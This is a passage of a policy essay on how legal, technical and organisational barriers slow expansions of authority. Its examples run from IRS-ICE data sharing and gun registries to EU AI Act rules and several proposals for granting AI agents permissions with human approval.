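Volokh's largest example is the US Constitution. Its supporters offered checks and balances, and later the Bill of Rights, to people who feared that even a small federal government would grow into a dominant one. The government grew far more than many of the founders expected. He thinks the constitutional limits probably slowed that growth, and that while they held, people who disagreed about the eventual goal could still cooperate on sensible first steps.

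### Equipment that can't be reused

Incompatible equipment directly raises the cost of the next step. If the council in the earlier example buys cameras too coarse to identify a face, it would have to replace them all to get face recognition (B). B then costs the full 11 million again, far more than the 4 million it is worth, so the council refuses. This protection doesn't depend on a judge's agreement, and it stays in place after an election.

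This protection also makes the cameras less useful to the council, because a camera that can't identify a passer-by can't identify a mugger either. It also weakens over time, since somebody can propose better cameras each time the city replaces old ones, and improved software may recognise faces in pictures that were once too poor. A software lock on a good camera avoids the loss of quality, but whoever controls the lock can remove it in an afternoon.

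Swire describes a similar choice about data. He imagines financial records in a vault 600 feet underground. Careful procedures, such as a judge's approval, can control what comes to the surface. If people don't trust the procedures, they can filter the data before it enters the vault. Cash already works this way, because a cash sale leaves no automatic record of who bought what.

Swire worries about the later decisions because of what he calls the privacy paradox. Most people dislike the idea of a government that can see all their purchases, but they tend to approve each particular use, such as finding parents who owe child support. Filtering takes those later choices away because the records are never made. It also rules out the good uses, since the missing records can't be recovered later.

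### Tax returns and immigration enforcement

Procedural rules protect American tax returns. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) needs people's names, addresses and incomes, so it can't filter them out. Congress tightened the rules in 1976, after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information. Section 6103 of the tax code now makes returns confidential unless the code itself contains an exception.

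There are many exceptions. State tax authorities, child-support agencies and student-aid officials can get some information. Investigators of crimes unrelated to tax generally need a court order to see what a taxpayer has filed. The head of an agency can get some other information, including an address, by written request. The request must give the taxpayer's name and address and explain why the information is relevant to a particular investigation or proceeding. An agency that needs a current address must therefore already have some address, which makes it hard to use the IRS as a general directory.

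The Trump administration tested this limit in 2025. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the IRS began processing requests that July from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The IRS accepted a request if the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, even if the number wasn't a real postal code. It had given ICE 47,289 records by the time a district court blocked the practice in November 2025, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026).

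On 8 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the block. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure broke the law in numerous ways, "most egregiously" by not requiring an actual address. She also objected that the procedure automated the review of millions of records without anyone checking that each disclosure was lawful. She called the government's complaint that the block hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

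The dispute isn't over, since the block is a preliminary injunction. The appeals court found that the arrangement "likely violates the law", in the words of Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said it disagreed and would keep using every lawful tool. Judges on another appeals court, the First Circuit, also sounded doubtful at a hearing about the exception for criminal investigations. They repeatedly suggested that the government's use of the exception could expose nearly anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

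In this case the shared machinery was already in place, since the IRS had the addresses and could match them to names by computer. Most of the remaining work was writing and checking individual requests, and the new procedure removed much of it without any change in the law. Officials could therefore lower the barrier on their own, but outsiders had to sue to restore it.

A court restored the barrier about four months after the processing began. By then, the IRS had handed over records for about 3.7% of the maximum number of people. The IRS may have found no usable match for many of the others, so that percentage doesn't show how many disclosures the court prevented. A court also can't undo an arrest already made using a disclosed address.

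Confidentiality probably supports the tax system too. An immigrant without legal status has more reason to file a return if the IRS won't pass their address to ICE. Volokh makes the same argument about rights, but this protection is statutory, so Congress can repeal it with an ordinary law.

### A ban on the first step

For guns, Congress went further and restricted the first step, registration. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 bars federal regulations that would set up a system for registering guns, their owners or their sales, or that would move dealers' sales records into a government facility. The older register of machine guns remained. Dealers keep the records of ordinary sales, so to trace a gun from a crime scene, federal staff ask the manufacturer where it went and follow the chain of sales to a dealer.

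Gun dealers who go out of business must send their records to the federal firearms bureau, which has scanned hundreds of millions of them. Congress has forbidden the bureau to make the collection searchable by owner's name, so its staff look through images much as they once looked through microfilm. This legally required technical barrier was strong when the records were on paper. Text-recognition software could now probably index the scans at modest cost, leaving the legal prohibition as the main protection.

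Such a ban prevents the first step, but the country also loses any benefits a register would have brought, such as quicker tracing. If Volokh's argument is right, opponents of confiscation could have worried less about registers after *D.C. v. Heller*, yet Congress has kept the ban. Perhaps the 5–4 decision didn't reassure those opponents enough, or perhaps they disliked registers for other reasons.

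### Rules for AI systems that change

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A customer who makes such a change can take on the provider's legal duties.

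Giving an ordinary office assistant permission to send mail would seldom trigger this rule, because sorting and answering mail isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses, but recruitment is. Suppose an employer uses an assistant to screen job applications, and the provider assessed it assuming that a recruiter reads every rejection before it goes out. If the employer or provider then let the assistant send rejections without that review, the change would probably affect compliance with the Act's human oversight requirement and so count as a substantial modification.

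The same switch would need no new assessment if the provider had planned for unattended sending and covered it in the first one. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a provider that plans ahead can cover broad future authority before any customer asks for it.

American rules for medical devices have a similar arrangement, with more outside scrutiny. The maker of a cleared device normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. A December 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan* in advance. Under FDA guidance on AI devices, the plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will test them, and their benefits and risks, and the changes should stay within the device's intended use. Once the plan is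 approved, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

A firm could use the same method for a mail assistant as for a medical device. It might plan to let the assistant start sending delivery confirmations once staff have checked 3,000 drafts (the figure from the earlier calculation) and found no serious mistake. Changing the setting would still take a minute, but the firm would have decided beforehand what evidence justified the change, and changing it before that evidence existed would break the plan.

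Both regimes approve a later step early, which makes that step easier to take, so the slope remains. But people make the decision while they are considering the whole sequence of steps.

Official guidance on agents is weaker. The concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is only a request for comments. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) reports that Singapore published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026, covering risk boundaries and human accountability. Neither document requires an ordinary firm to treat unattended sending as a new decision.

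### Four proposals for authorising agents

Companies therefore mostly have to write their own rules. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, rate each system twice on five-level scales. The capability rating covers what the system can do and sets an upper limit on the permission rating, which covers what the company lets it do. Reviewers then lower the permission rating until they find the risk acceptable.

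At the second permission level, an agent only advises. At the third, it acts, but either a person must approve its actions or the company must be able to reverse them or limit the damage. At the fourth, it pursues a goal without approval for each step, even if some steps can't be reversed. A mail assistant that drafts replies would be at about the second level, and one that sends them after approval at the third. One that sends them without approval belongs at the fourth, unless the company adds a safeguard such as a ten-minute delay during which staff can cancel a message.

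ExxonMobil runs two systems at one level of autonomy below their capability. One finds gaps in drilling data and could repair them unaided, but a person approves consequential repairs because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oilfield reports a year and only gives advice, because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well is hard to reverse.

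This separation prevents the argument that an agent should have more authority because it has become more capable. But it also makes later increases in authority easier. A company can raise an agent's permitted level without reassessing its capability, which Zheng and colleagues present as an advantage. Each increase reuses the existing capability rating and needs only a new risk review, and how thorough that review is depends on the reviewers.

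In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) makes an AI agent's authority depend on evidence that is still valid. A person or organisation sets the maximum authority, and software works out how much of it the current evidence and policy support. Each change in authority starts a new numbered *epoch*, and every approval carries the number of the epoch in which it was given.

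In Shajari's example, software approves a share trade in epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the trade reaches the front of the queue, the gateway rejects it because its approval is out of date. A firm could use the same method for an assistant that sends mail. If the firm had tested the assistant's accuracy with one model, switching to another could limit the assistant to drafting until somebody repeated the tests, and queued messages would need approval again.

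Authority can also recover or expand automatically, up to the ceiling, when better evidence arrives. That evidence would justify the change better than a tired person's click does. But if an administrator sets a high ceiling on the first day, months later an agent might gain the power to send without any further human decision about granting it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would let permissions for routine, reversible work stand indefinitely. An agent doing high-stakes work would get access only when it needed it and only while the task lasted, with human approval where appropriate. An agent that hands part of a task to another agent could pass on only the permissions that part requires. If an agent's reputation score fell suddenly or a monitor flagged its behaviour, its access would end automatically.

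They class sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible, so a mail assistant might keep its permission to draft but have to ask again for permission to send. How often it asked would depend on what counts as a task. If every reply is a task, it would have to ask before sending each message. If the task is to confirm this week's deliveries, one approval might cover a hundred messages.

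Cuneo and colleagues give the most direct rule about expansion. For each use of an agent, a company records an *operating envelope*, which lists permitted and prohibited actions, accounts, data, limits, required approvals and how long the mandate lasts. Staff may narrow or suspend an agent's activity as a protective measure, but "Expansion requires a new decision." The company may reuse an earlier project's tests and equipment after checking that they still apply, but not its authorisation.

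One example is a fictional bank whose assistant explains bills and prepares payments. The customer approves each payment, and the approval covers only that payee, amount and date, so changing the payee requires a new approval. If the bank later wanted the assistant to manage investments, it could reuse the login and record-keeping systems, which makes this a cost-lowering slope. But the legal requirements deliberately stay in place, so the bank would still need a new mandate and new tests.

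### A platform that still asks

PegasusAI Studio, the scientists' computing platform, has kept its approval prompts for a related reason. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three settings. At "assist" the agent only proposes changes, at "approve" it acts but asks before the riskier steps, and at "autopilot" it never asks. The default is "approve", which prompts the user before each job even if they have turned off confirmation for routine commands. No type of action that still needs approval has been moved to autopilot.

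The designers' stated principle is "Autonomy must follow evidence." For instance, they would want to know how often repairs work without human correction before letting the agent resubmit a repaired job by itself. The platform therefore records what happens after each failure. Once the user has run the job again, it prompts them to say whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The designers limit how often this prompt appears so that users don't learn to dismiss it. They had no answers to analyse when they wrote, and so no basis for loosening the setting.

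The agent was still useful with the prompts in place. In one case it was rebuilding the image analysis behind the first picture of a black hole, and two runs failed. The agent found that three of the four required software packages were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval, and resubmitted the job. All 55 parts of the third run succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. Thareja and colleagues chose the cases themselves, and most users so far have been the platform's developers or people who already knew the underlying software.

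| Approach | What broader authority requires | What happens if nobody acts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A new risk review, but no new capability rating | The permitted level stays the same | Two systems in use, no comparison |
| Shajari | Sufficient current evidence, below a set ceiling | Authority shrinks if the evidence stops applying | Tests with a simulated broker |
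| Tomašev and colleagues | A new grant for each high-stakes task | The grant ends with the task | Proposal only |
| Cuneo and colleagues | A new recorded decision | The mandate runs until its set end | Fictional example only |
| PegasusAI Studio | Evidence that the action works without correction | The agent keeps asking | Case studies, mostly by developers |

Nobody has compared any of these methods with ordinary permission settings, so we don't know whether they prevent mistakes or how much work they delay. Shajari's tests show that the software can reject an outdated trade, but not that a company would choose sensible evidence or a sensible ceiling.

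### The price of friction

A rule that makes the firm's staff approve all 5,000 messages a year would use up the 50 hours that unattended sending was meant to save, and approval fatigue would weaken whatever protection the rule gave.

The firm can require new decisions about authority without requiring a prompt for every action. Suppose its permission to send expires each month, and the administrator spends half an hour reviewing the recorded mistakes before renewing it. The reviews take six hours a year, which leaves 44 of the 50 hours saved. Twelve decisions a year are also few enough to take seriously, though the administrator may review the mistakes less carefully after many renewals.

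Delay can be harmful. If an agent guards a network against attacks, a person who has to approve each defensive step may respond too late. Expiry dates also need care, because a permission that ends at midnight could leave the network undefended. For that kind of work, advance approval with strict limits makes more sense than frequent requests for permission.

### Taking authority back

Another objection is that these measures are unnecessary, because a permission system makes authority as easy to withdraw as to grant. If unattended sending turns out badly, the administrator can change the rule back. ExxonMobil's framework partly relies on this, since it lets a company move an agent down a level as easily as up.

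The objection is mostly right about the setting itself, although some products have made permission harder to withdraw than to grant. The larger obstacle to withdrawing it comes from what people do after they grant it. Once the assistant sends the firm's mail, the manager gives other work to the employee who used to answer it, and new staff never learn which supplier needs a phone call instead. Customers get used to replies within minutes, and other software may start to depend on those replies.

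Suppose the firm saves 50 hours a year by letting the assistant send mail but loses 60 hours a year to the assistant's mistakes. The firm would have refused had it known this at the outset. After a year it does know, but returning to the old arrangement would take 30 hours of retraining and rearranging duties. Withdrawing the permission saves only 10 hours a year, so the firm would need three years to recover those 30 hours. A manager who thinks about the next quarter will leave the permission in place, so the firm stays stuck for a while even though the setting itself is as easy to change as ever.

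The 30 hours are invented, and there is little direct evidence on how hard it is for organisations to withdraw authority from AI agents. Research on doctors suggests that lost skill could make it harder. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop. The software also only gave advice, while AI agents can act on their own.

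Aviation has faced this problem for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken the skills pilots would need if those systems failed. The firm could likewise have staff answer the mail themselves one working day a week. That would give up about 10 of the 50 hours saved each year, but somebody would still know how to do the job.
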